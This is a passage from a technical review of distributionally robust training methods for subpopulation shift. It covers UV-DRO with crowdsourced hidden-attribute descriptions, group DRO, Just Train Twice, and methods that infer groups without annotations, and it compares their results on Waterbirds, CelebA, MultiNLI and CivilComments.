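Srivastava and colleagues require the model to do well on every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. With $\alpha$ = 20%, that means every possible fifth of the data. To prepare the model for the clinic, they would have to set $\alpha$ to at most 10%, the share of smokers in the training data.

The worst loss over all such subpopulations has a convenient formula:

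$$\inf_{\eta} \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] + \eta \right\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a cutoff, and the plus sign means that losses below it count as zero. If a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples and 3.0 on the other 10%, its average loss is 0.39. The high-loss examples make up half of the worst fifth, so the average loss there is 1.55. The formula gives the same number when the cutoff is 0.1, since 0.1 × 2.9 / 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.55.

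Allowing any combination of $x$ and $y$ to define a subpopulation is too pessimistic, because the worst subpopulation then contains the model's mistakes, including those that no model could avoid. If a model gets 10% of examples wrong, its error rate on the worst fifth is 50%, whichever examples it gets wrong. Minimising the error on the worst subpopulation is then the same as minimising the average error.

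Defining subpopulations by $x$ alone is too optimistic. The share of non-obese patients can change, but their risk stays at 7.5%, so this definition can never represent the clinic. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed this version in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* and warned about its weakness. The definition suits tasks where people derive the label from $x$, but not predicting whether an offender will reoffend, where unrecorded factors such as income may differ between groups.

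UV-DRO defines subpopulations by $x$ and $c$ together. One might be "non-obese people who have smoked", and the loss is averaged over everyone in it, sick and healthy. Training then accounts for the 30% risk without optimizing for a group made up only of the model's mistakes.

### The UV-DRO objective

That average, $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x, c]$, is hard to estimate because each image or patient usually appears only once. Replacing it with the single observed loss gives the pessimistic version again. Duchi and colleagues point out that several labels for the same $x$ would solve the problem, but nobody can collect them when $x$ describes a unique person. UV-DRO instead assumes that similar examples have similar average losses.

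One way to understand the method is as a contest. An adversary gives each training example a weight $h_i \geq 0$ and tries to make the weighted loss as large as possible, under two rules:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^2 \leq 1, \qquad h_i - h_j \leq L\big(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert + \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert\big).$$

The first rule limits the total weight. The second forces examples that are close in both $x$ and $c$ to have similar weights, and a smaller $L$ makes this rule stricter. The adversary therefore can't put weight on one odd image, such as an upside-down 4, without also putting weight on images that look similar and have similar descriptions.

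The trainer minimises an equivalent expression, in which the adversary has disappeared:

$$\inf_{\eta \geq 0,\, B \geq 0} \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i - \sum_{j}(B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2} + \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert + \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert\big)B_{ij} + \eta.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ is again the cutoff, so examples the model already handles well drop out. $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty per unit proportional to the distance between them. An isolated high loss next to many low ones can be spread among them with little penalty until it falls below the cutoff. When a whole neighbourhood has high loss, spreading it out would require moving it farther and incur a larger penalty, so the model must reduce the loss instead.

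The formula is more conservative than the simple worst-fifth calculation because it squares the losses above the cutoff. Srivastava and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20% in all their experiments. At that setting, the first rule lets the adversary put all its weight on a group as small as $\alpha^2$, or 4% of the data, as long as the smoothness rule allows it.

The distance between two values of $c$ has to be computed from free-text descriptions. The researchers used Sent2Vec, which turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two descriptions depends on the angle between their vectors, so "rotated 180 degrees" should be close to "it was rotated" and far from "cut off at the bottom half". They averaged the distances over two annotations per example. Each worker also described many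 examples, because a person who writes "turn" for one rotation will probably write "turn" for the next.

### How accurate the descriptions must be

Workers' sentences and true rotation angles are different kinds of things, so nobody can subtract one from the other to measure the error. Proposition 2 avoids this problem by imagining two translations, $f$ from true attributes to descriptions and $g$ back again. Let $R_L$ be the robust loss under the true attributes, $R^*$ its lowest possible value and $\bar{\theta}^*$ the best model that training on the descriptions can find. Then

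$$R_L(\bar{\theta}^*) - R^* \leq (K_f K_g - 1)\,R^* + \frac{LM}{\alpha}\,(K_g A_f + A_g).$$

The left side is the excess robust loss that results from using descriptions instead of the truth. The first term on the right measures distortion, since $K_f$ and $K_g$ are the largest factors by which the translations stretch distances. If descriptions keep all distances in proportion, the term is zero. If they double some distances and halve others, $K_f$ and $K_g$ are both 2, and the term is three times the best achievable loss.

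The second term measures noise. $A_f$ is the average transport distance between what workers write and a perfect translation of the true attribute, and $A_g$ is the same in the other direction. $M$ is the largest possible loss. Dividing by $\alpha$ means the same errors can do more damage when the trainer wants to protect smaller subpopulations.

The proof shows that, for any model, the robust loss under descriptions is at most $K_f$ times the true robust loss plus noise, and the true robust loss is at most $K_g$ times the robust loss under descriptions plus noise. Chaining the two inequalities gives the result.

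Workers therefore don't have to name the hidden attribute, as long as their answers are close together when the true attributes are. But the bound is an upper limit on the harm, and a team that lacks the true attribute can't calculate it. The bound can justify trying the method, but a requester can't use it to determine how many wrong descriptions are too many.

Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion without crowdsourcing. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou et al., 2022) proved that a trainer can find the best predictor for a changed population using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden variable. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl et al., 2024) did so without reconstructing the hidden variable, and outperformed methods that tried to reconstruct it. The 2022 method needs unlabelled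 data from the new population, whereas UV-DRO needs none.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) examines what happens when proxies are not informative enough. If a proxy looks the same for two hidden values, the trainer can recover only a blend of the two. For example, crowdworkers can't tell an upside-down 8 from an upright one. That confusion is harmless because the digit is an 8 either way, but it would matter if workers used the same words for two conditions that change the label differently.

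### A patient who lies

The first experiment is a simulation with no human annotators. A doctor predicts pregnancy, represented as a number $y$, from the patient's own report $x_1$ and a clinical measurement $x_2$. Adolescents are more likely than adults to lie about their sexual activity, and a wrong prediction matters because some acne drugs harm a fetus. The hidden attribute is the patient's honesty. The report equals $y$ if the patient is honest and $-y$ if the patient lies, and the measurement equals $y$ plus random noise.

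When 5% of the training patients lie, ordinary training should give the report a weight of about 0.82 and the measurement about 0.09 (taking the stated spreads of 2 and 4 as variances). In the test population, where 80% lie, that model's squared error is about 4.9, compared with 2.0 for always predicting the average and 1.3 for using the measurement alone.

Srivastava and colleagues varied the share of liars in the training data from 5% to 80%. UV-DRO consistently gave more relative weight to the clinical measurement than ordinary training did, and its test loss was lower. There was no gain when the program guessed honesty from $x_1$ and $x_2$ without access to $y$. With $y$, the program can determine honesty by checking whether the report matches the truth.

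### Digits and police stops

The second experiment used the digit task from earlier, with 4,000 training images, about 10% of them upside down, and a test set of only upside-down images. The researchers did not tell the workers which transformations were possible. The third experiment used 2,000 records of stops by New York police between 2003 and 2014. The model had to predict whether a stop ended in an arrest from 27 possible observations, such as "furtive movements". In training, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. The hidden attribute was the location, but the researchers asked workers only which factors they thought had led to the stop and its outcome.

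| Training method | Accuracy, upside-down digits | Accuracy, Brooklyn stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 60.5% |
| Robust training without hidden attributes | 41–43% | No better than ordinary training |
| UV-DRO with crowdsourced attributes | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO with oracle annotations | 52% | About 64% |

Robust training without attributes brought no improvement in either case, so the gains came from information about $c$. On the digits, the crowd's descriptions added 5 of the 9 points that perfect annotations could add. On the police stops, they added a little under half of a much smaller possible gain. Crowdsourcing achieved the lower end of each range of improvement given in the paper's abstract, 5–10% and 1.5–5%.

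With oracle annotations, the gain on digits grew as the shift became more extreme. It reached 15 points when only 5% of the training images were upside down, and some gain remained even when 60% were.

Both experiments have limits. The researchers created the digit shift themselves, and asking workers which transformation an image had undergone told them what kind of attribute to look for. That information is available in few real projects. The police data are a fairer test, but the gain there was 1.5 points, and on a test set of 1,000 stops, chance alone could move a score near 60% by about that much.

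Both classifiers were also logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. It can't read upright and upside-down digits equally well, so it matters which of them the trainer emphasises. A large neural network can fit both, much as Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted every training group almost perfectly, and this leaves an adversary few high losses to emphasise. With such a network, UV-DRO would need some further constraint, which these experiments did not include.

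Scale is another difficulty. The researchers used small training sets because annotation was expensive, and two descriptions for each of 4,000 images comes to 8,000 descriptions. The table $B$ has an entry for every pair of examples, which means 16 million entries for the digits and would mean a trillion for a million images.

### Did the workers know where the stops happened?

Srivastava and colleagues trained models to predict the borough. Accuracy was 61.3% with the officers' observations alone and 64.8% when the models also used the words from the workers' descriptions. The researchers concluded that the annotations provide information about location that the observations do not.

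A third model, given the observations and the arrest outcome but no annotations, reached 65.9%. The workers had seen the outcome, so their words may have helped mainly by repeating it. The words that pointed to Brooklyn, such as "cleared" and "unrelated", might just describe stops that ended without an arrest, and those that pointed to Manhattan, such as "weapon", "armed" and "gang", might just describe stops that ended with one. The researchers instead read the list as a sign that race and police judgement mattered more in Brooklyn. A fourth model with observations, outcome and words would have helped decide between the two readings.

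An annotator who sees only $x$ and $y$ cannot know more about a particular stop's location than $x$ and $y$ reveal. Workers add general knowledge of how $x$, $y$ and $c$ are related, which the training data lack because nobody recorded $c$. That knowledge is enough to determine $c$ for a 9 shape with the label 6, but it helps very little in determining where a police stop took place.

General knowledge can also be wrong. In *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks* (2018), 726 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one thing caused another. A majority saw a causal link in 80% of known cause-and-effect pairs, but also in 40% of randomly matched pairs. *Belief Miner* (2024) compared crowdworkers' causal beliefs with experts' and found that many workers overestimated the effect of certain factors. Workers with mistaken beliefs were less confident, which suggests that asking workers how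 confident they are could help identify errors. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) recommends repeating and rephrasing questions to expose inconsistent beliefs. These checks, which the paper describes as immature, would not catch a mistaken belief that all workers hold consistently.

UV-DRO tolerates some false explanations, because they do no harm if workers give them to the right examples. But if workers attribute every fruitless stop to racism, the descriptions only sort the stops by outcome.

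### Describing a failure once instead of every example

Later researchers kept the free text but asked for much less of it. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) trained an image model, then showed 26 non-experts recruited on Prolific which images of a class it got right and wrong. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, split the training images of that class by the phrase. Robust training then minimised the loss on whichever part had the higher loss. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

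| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Phrases from the average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Phrases from the best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
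| Robust training with true groups | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On hair colour, a few words from an ordinary participant gave results within six points of those from a full set of group annotations, though much of the gain comes from balancing the two classes. On the bird dataset, the average participant's phrases raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 12. The results also overstate how well the participants did, because Lee and colleagues used each person's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy, which a team without group annotations could not measure.

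This takes much less work than describing every example, and participants noticed problems that nobody had asked about, such as errors on "dirty blonde" hair. But CLIP can only find attributes that are visible in the picture. It could find forests behind waterbirds but not upside-down 6s among the 9s, because that requires each image's label. For attributes that the input does not show, someone still has to consider the examples one by one.

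### Asking a language model

Language models can now both name possible attributes and annotate examples with them. In *GELDA*, Kabra and Lewis (2023) had a language model list the attributes that might matter for a type of picture, such as "a photo of a bird", and had image models label each picture with them. They did this because experimenters who write such lists themselves leave blind spots. *LADDER* (2024) goes further and uses its machine-made annotations to retrain the last layer of a classifier. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes misleading patterns, each with a small piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. All of these methods look for attributes that are present in the input.

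*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to what the crowdworkers did. It aims to estimate the effect of a treatment rather than to predict labels, but its method, ProCI, shows a language model the outcome as well as the recorded data. In one illustration, the model proposes economic status as a hidden influence on who receives surgery and who recovers, then estimates that status for each patient from their scan, treatment and recovery.

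On data from a job-training programme, the researchers combined ProCI with five standard estimators and two language models. The error on new data fell in seven of the ten combinations and rose in three, more than doubling in one. The check on whether the invented attribute is good enough also depends on outcomes guessed by the language model, so an attribute based on a mistaken belief about the world could pass.

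The researchers also found that a language model asked directly for each person's value tended to give many people the same one, so they had to ask it for a probability distribution for each person and draw the values at random. UV-DRO would need the same precaution. A model that always gives its most likely answer would remove the rare cases that robust training is supposed to protect, just as the annotator who marks no non-obese patient as a smoker does.

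## The case for training without attribute annotations

Robust training can improve accuracy on the blond men in the celebrity photographs only after someone has recorded the sex of the person in all 162,770 training images. At a hypothetical five cents an image, this would cost more than $8,000, nearly all of it for photographs that ordinary training already handles well. Some images also have no single correct annotation, such as the bird photographs with both land and water in the background in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023). The case for training without annotations is that the hard group can often be identified from the model's mistakes. The strength of this case depends on how much accurate annotations would have improved the results.

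### What accurate annotations buy

Sagawa and colleagues call their version of robust training group DRO. It works as a contest, like UV-DRO, but the adversary sets one weight $q_g$ for each group instead of one for each example:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and the weights add up to one. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same objective as the one given earlier. In practice the weights shift gradually:

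1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.01. After 100 examples from each, the first group has 87% of the weight. An earlier method moved straight to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings.

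The table gives worst-group accuracy after a wide search for good settings. The method in the middle column uses the same annotations more simply, by drawing training examples equally often from every group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal draws from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

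Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling equally from each group did nearly as well as group DRO on the images, but worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs. Equal sampling gave the rarest sentence-pair group too much weight and the others too little, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight only while its loss is high.

These gains depend on regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues let the networks fit every training example, group DRO did no better on blond men than ordinary training. When they penalised large parameter values a thousand times more heavily than usual, group DRO's accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8%. Under the heavy penalty, ordinary training got only 40.4% of the blond men right even in the training data. A trainer without attribute annotations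 can use this failure, because the errors are visible in the training data.

### Using the first model's mistakes

If a restrained model fails on the hard groups in its own training data, then its mistakes are a rough list of their members. The method in *Just Train Twice* uses this list directly:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early enough that it can't memorise the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
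3. Train a second model in which each of those examples counts several times.

The list is crude. On Waterbirds it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the list. More than half of it was waterbirds on water, which the first model often misclassified because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, but replacing every listed image with another from the same group barely changed it, at 86.0%. The second model needed roughly the right mix of groups, and it made little difference which images from each group were on the list.

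*Just Train Twice* compares its method with a variant of the pessimistic robust training in the previous section. At each step, the variant trains on the share of examples that currently have the highest loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on hair colour, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Both methods favour examples that the model gets wrong. The main difference is that Just Train Twice selects these examples once, while the variant keeps changing its selection, so the share of waterbirds on land in the variant's selection swung between 1% and 10%. When the researchers updated the Just Train Twice selection every ten rounds of training, accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 77.1%. They had no theory of why a fixed selection works better.

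Across four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of religion, race or sexuality are the misleading clue. The method closed nearly all of the gap on the comments but only about half on the sentence pairs.

### Annotating a few examples and predicting the rest

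*Just Train Twice* needs a small annotated validation set to choose its settings. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how much more useful those annotations become when they are also used for training. The method trains a second network to predict the attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph. This network trains first on the annotated examples, then also on its own confident predictions for unannotated ones. Finally, it predicts the attribute for the whole training set, and group DRO uses those predictions in place of human annotations.

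A rare group can be heavily outnumbered at the second step. The predictor had only four blond men to learn from when it used a twentieth of the celebrity validation set. A single confidence cut-off then admitted 45,897 women who were not blond and 712 blond men, which taught the predictor to favour the majority. Nam and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group, so that every group supplied between 501 and 716 examples. The predictor's accuracy on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

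The attribute predictor still got the sex of about a quarter of the blond men wrong, but the final classifier reached 86.7% accuracy on its worst group, less than two points below group DRO with full annotations. On Waterbirds, a predictor trained on just 58 annotated images, only six of them from the worst group, led to a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%.

### Groups as probabilities

A predictor that is 60% sure of its guess passes on the same annotation as one that is 99% sure. Ghosal and Li keep the uncertainty. If a photograph of a duck on a lakeshore has a 70% probability of a land background, then 0.7 of its loss counts towards "waterbirds on land" and 0.3 towards "waterbirds on water". Their method, PG-DRO, minimises

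$$\max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i Q_{ig}\, \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i Q_{ig},$$

where $Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The second term comes from Sagawa and colleagues, and $C$ is a number that the trainer chooses. It adds more to the loss of small groups, because a network's accuracy drops further between training and test on a group with few examples. In one Waterbirds network the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest.

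Ghosal and Li used the same attribute predictor to compare assigning each image to its most probable group with using the group probabilities. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with the most probable group and 91.0% with probabilities. On hair colour, the figures were 88.6% and 90.0%. Keeping only the most likely answer did harm, as in the smoking example.

They also tried a predictor that had seen no annotated examples. Worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on hair colour. Models that match images to text, such as the one used in Clarify, make this kind of prediction easy.

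These predictors use only the input, so all of them would miss an upside-down 6. *Just Train Twice* does better in that case because it compares the model's answer with the label.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far train a whole network at least twice. Retraining only the last layer takes less computation and far fewer examples. Most of an image network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer adds them up with weights to get an answer. A network trained in the ordinary way often has features for both the bird and the background but weights them badly, and retraining the last layer corrects the weights.

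One such method, deep feature reweighting, uses a validation set with known groups and throws away examples until all groups are the same size. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) lists its worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on hair colour.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, removed the need for known groups. Their method is called Regularized Annotation of Domains, or RAD, and has two steps:

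1. Train a last layer on the unbalanced data with a heavy penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets most weights to zero, so the classifier can use only a few of the most predictive features. In unbalanced data, those tend to be the misleading ones. Mark every example that it gets wrong as "minority" and the rest as "majority".
2. Train a new last layer on all the data, counting each "minority" example several times, with a penalty of the same kind.

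Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the kind of penalty used in the first step. When Stromberg and colleagues replaced it with the more common penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on hair colour and from 81.6% to 51.2% on the comments.

Comparing RAD with last-layer retraining that balances the true groups shows what RAD loses when good annotations are available. The table also includes a simpler method that balances only the target labels and uses no attribute information.

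| Dataset | Plain retraining | Target labels balanced | RAD | True groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 44.3% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Comments | 58.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

RAD is useful mainly on hair colour, where it came within three points of using the true groups. On the comments, balancing the toxic and harmless ones did as well as either RAD or the true groups. Waterbirds is a weak test because the retraining images already had equal numbers of each bird on land and on water. On the sentence pairs, RAD closed about a third of the gap. These comparisons used perfect annotations, and RAD does better than using the annotated groups when some annotations are wrong, as the next section describes.

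### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou find the groups in yet another way. They look for an attribute that predicts the label well in the training data but less well, or differently, in a second dataset where the groups occur in other proportions. In the Waterbirds training set, a bird on water is a waterbird about 85% of the time. In the validation set it is one only 23% of the time. The shape of a bird's feet has the same meaning in both, so a classifier that seeks out the link that changes will settle on the background. Their method, GIC, trains the attribute classifier to minimise

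$$H(y, \hat{a}) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a}) \,\|\, P_{\text{second}}(y \mid \hat{a})\big).$$

The first term is small when the predicted attribute $\hat{a}$ agrees closely with the label $y$ in the training data. The second term grows when the relationship between $\hat{a}$ and $y$ differs between the two datasets. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. A variant of the objective works when the second dataset has no labels.

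Among the celebrity photographs in which this classifier misjudged the person's sex, 91.7% showed women with short hair and the rest showed men with long hair. Han and Zou found that such errors harm methods that resample the groups, because they put more blond women into the small group of blond men. The same errors can help a method that blends pairs of images with the same label but different attributes. Blending a long-haired woman with a long-haired man leaves the long hair in place, while blending her with a short-haired woman misjudged as a man breaks the link between long hair and blondness.

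### How large the remaining gap is

This table gives worst-group accuracy for all five methods. The number in brackets is the difference in percentage points from the same study's result with full attribute annotations. That result comes from group DRO for the first three methods, from blending with the true groups for GIC, and from the last-layer method with balanced groups for RAD.

| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Comments |
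|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (−4.7) | 81.1 (−7.8) | 72.6 (−5.1) | 69.3 (−0.6) |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0 (−0.2) | 89.8 (+1.3) | 76.6 (0.0) | 69.9 (+0.8) |
| PG-DRO | 91.0 (+0.3) | 90.0 (+1.3) | 78.9 (+1.4) | 73.6 (+4.5) |
| GIC | 86.3 (−2.9) | 89.4 (+0.1) | – | 72.5 (−0.1) |
| RAD | 92.5 (+0.4) | 83.5 (−2.6) | 68.5 (−5.8) | 81.6 (+0.5) |

RAD's scores on the comments are higher than the others' partly because Stromberg and colleagues considered only whether a comment mentioned a minority group, while *Just Train Twice* took the worst result over sixteen overlapping groups.

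Several methods appear to do better with guessed attributes than group DRO does with true ones. Some of that is probably chance. The hair-colour test set contains only 180 blond men, so a lead of 1.3 points is two or three photographs. The same method also scores differently when different researchers run it. Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, while Nam and colleagues got 89.2%. *Just Train Twice* reports 72.6% for ordinary training on that dataset, and Han and Zou report 62.6%. Stromberg and colleagues reimplemented a rival last-layer method, called misclassification SELF, and got 64.0% on the sentence pairs where its inventors published 72.2%. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore mean little, though gaps of five to eight points are harder to dismiss.

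The methods that rely on a model's mistakes account for most of the larger gaps, and both fell more than five points short on the sentence pairs. Negation words mislead the model less strongly in the sentence pairs than backgrounds or sex do in the images. The worst group made up 1.0% of the sentence pairs and only 2.2% of the first model's mistakes, so the mistakes were a poor guide to which group an example belonged to. Nam and colleagues came within a fraction of a point of full annotation on the same data by annotating 4,123 pairs, while the training set has more than 200,000. A few annotations are much more useful than a list of mistakes when the misleading clue is weak.

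### The annotations that remain

Critics reply that these methods still depend on annotations. *Just Train Twice* requires choosing how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. The researchers chose the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they could compute only because its groups were annotated. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. Both of the lower figures are worse than ordinary training achieves with well-chosen settings. The settings with the best average accuracy used longer training and weaker regularisation, under which the first model makes few mistakes for the second to learn from.

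The other methods also rely on annotated validation data. Han and Zou stop training when worst-group accuracy on that data is highest, and they observe that the rival methods in the "no group labels" part of their table do the same. Ghosal and Li chose their models this way too. Stromberg and colleagues tuned RAD's three settings on a clean, annotated half of the validation set, and they describe tuning without such data as an open problem.

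*Just Train Twice* kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 annotated validation images, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. On hair colour it did as well with 993 images as with nearly 20,000. That result is partly luck, because a sample of 993 contains about eight blond men and each of them moves the validation score by 12 points. Still, a project that needs only a few hundred annotations can afford to have an expert make them or several people check each one. The quality of crowdsourced attributes is then a much smaller worry than for a project that has to annotate a whole training set.

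A project can't learn which attribute to annotate from the small validation set, because someone has to suspect the background before anyone can mark it on 119 images. The free-text questions that Srivastava and colleagues put to crowdworkers are meant to help identify the attribute, as are the incomplete sentences in Clarify. The two approaches can work together, with people naming the likely attribute and a predictor trained on a few annotations labeling it in the rest of the data.

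### When a wrong label looks like a hard example

The second objection is that collecting a model's mistakes also collects examples with false labels, not just those from hard groups. Suppose 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random and the first model predicts from the background alone. It gets about 670 training images wrong. Only 216 of them, about a third, are correctly labeled birds on the unusual background. The rest are birds on their usual background with false labels, and the second model trains hardest on these too.

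Accurate attributes do not prevent this, because each group depends on the label as well as the attribute. Even if every background were recorded correctly, the group "waterbirds on land" would contain 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds. Group DRO would then put its weight on a group in which seven of every eight labels are wrong.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, found that label errors at a rate of 10% were enough to impair methods that look for high losses on both Waterbirds and hair colour. Their own method looks for examples where the model is undecided. Its measure is the entropy of the model's answer,

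$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. A sparrow in a forest with the false label "waterbird" presents no conflict, since the bird and the background both point to "landbird". If the model is 98% sure of that, the loss is 3.9 but the entropy is only 0.10. For a duck in a forest, the bird points one way and the background the other. If the model is torn between the two, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69, the highest entropy possible with two classes. Ranking by loss puts the mislabelled sparrow first, and ranking by entropy puts the duck first.

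Oh and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many yes-or-no features. The examples with the highest entropy are very likely to be those where the misleading clues point to the wrong label. The share of false labels among them is no higher than in the whole dataset, whereas it is higher among examples with high loss. Neural networks can memorise false labels and are often overconfident. The first network was therefore a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of parameter values instead of a single set, and they trained it with a loss that limits the influence of any one example and a penalty on overconfidence. They then trained a second network on data in which the uncertain examples appeared more often. In their tests with randomly flipped labels, the second network had higher worst-group accuracy than the rival methods.

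The approach needs a first model that bases its predictions at least partly on the bird. A model that uses only the background would misclassify the duck with high confidence, so the duck would have low entropy. The problem is worse for RAD, because its first step deliberately produces a classifier that relies on the misleading features. Stromberg and colleagues left errors in the target labels to later work and suggested combining RAD with a loss that is robust to them.

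Another remedy, tried in 2024, is to correct the labels before looking for the hard group. The method adjusts each example's label using the labels of its nearest neighbours, the examples with the most similar features, so that an isolated false label is outvoted. This works for the sparrow, whose neighbours are other landbirds in forests. But if the features describe the background more than the bird, the duck's neighbours are also landbirds in forests, and the method would replace its correct label with a false one.

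None of this is enough for the rotated digits, because an upside-down 6 with the correct label looks almost the same as an upright 9 mislabelled as a 6. The model confidently predicts 9 for both, so selecting examples by entropy misses them and selecting by loss picks them together. Crowdworkers could not tell them apart either, since they too would infer the rotation from the label.

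## What shuffled or wrong hidden attributes do to accuracy

Hidden attributes are worth paying for only if they still improve accuracy when annotators make mistakes. Two teams tested this by corrupting the attributes and leaving the target labels unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the crowd's descriptions of digits and police stops, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share they shuffled. Stromberg and colleagues flipped attributes at random in five datasets. Accuracy on the worst group collapsed in one, declined steadily in two and hardly changed in the other two.

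### Shuffling the crowd's descriptions

With the workers' descriptions intact, UV-DRO classified 48% of the upside-down digits correctly, compared with 43% for ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues then shuffled six shares of the descriptions, from 2% to 75%, and fitted a straight line relating accuracy to the share shuffled. The line's R², the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for, was 0.89 for the digits and 0.91 for the police stops. With every description shuffled, UV-DRO classified 42% of the digits correctly. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 48% to 42%, it drops 0.6 percentage points for every 10% of descriptions shuffled.

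There is a theoretical reason to expect something like a straight line. One term of the UV-DRO bound grows with the transport distance between the workers' descriptions and the truth. After a shuffle of share $s$, an example keeps its own description with probability $1-s$ and gets a random one with probability $s$. Only the share $s$ of the probability has to move, so the distance from the original descriptions is exactly $s$ times what a full shuffle would produce. If the unshuffled descriptions serve as the reference, the distortion factors in the bound both equal 1, and it becomes

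$$R_L(\theta_s) - R^* \leq \frac{2LM}{\alpha}\, s\, D.$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the model trained on the partly shuffled descriptions, $R^*$ is the lowest possible robust loss under the original descriptions, and $D$ is the average distance between an example's own description and a random one. The bound on the increase in robust loss is proportional to the shuffled fraction.

The actual damage can vary in any way below that limit as more descriptions are shuffled, and for large shuffles the limit doesn't rule out any loss. Srivastava and colleagues used $L = 1$ and $\alpha$ = 20% on the digits, which makes the right-hand side $10MsD$. If descriptions of different transformations are one unit apart and descriptions of the same one are identical, $D$ is 0.34, since 80% of the images were unaltered, 10% rotated and 10% partly covered. The limit then reaches $M$, the largest loss any model can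 have, when 29% of the descriptions have been shuffled. Two of the six shuffled levels, 50% and 75%, are above 29%.

### How much an R² of 0.9 proves

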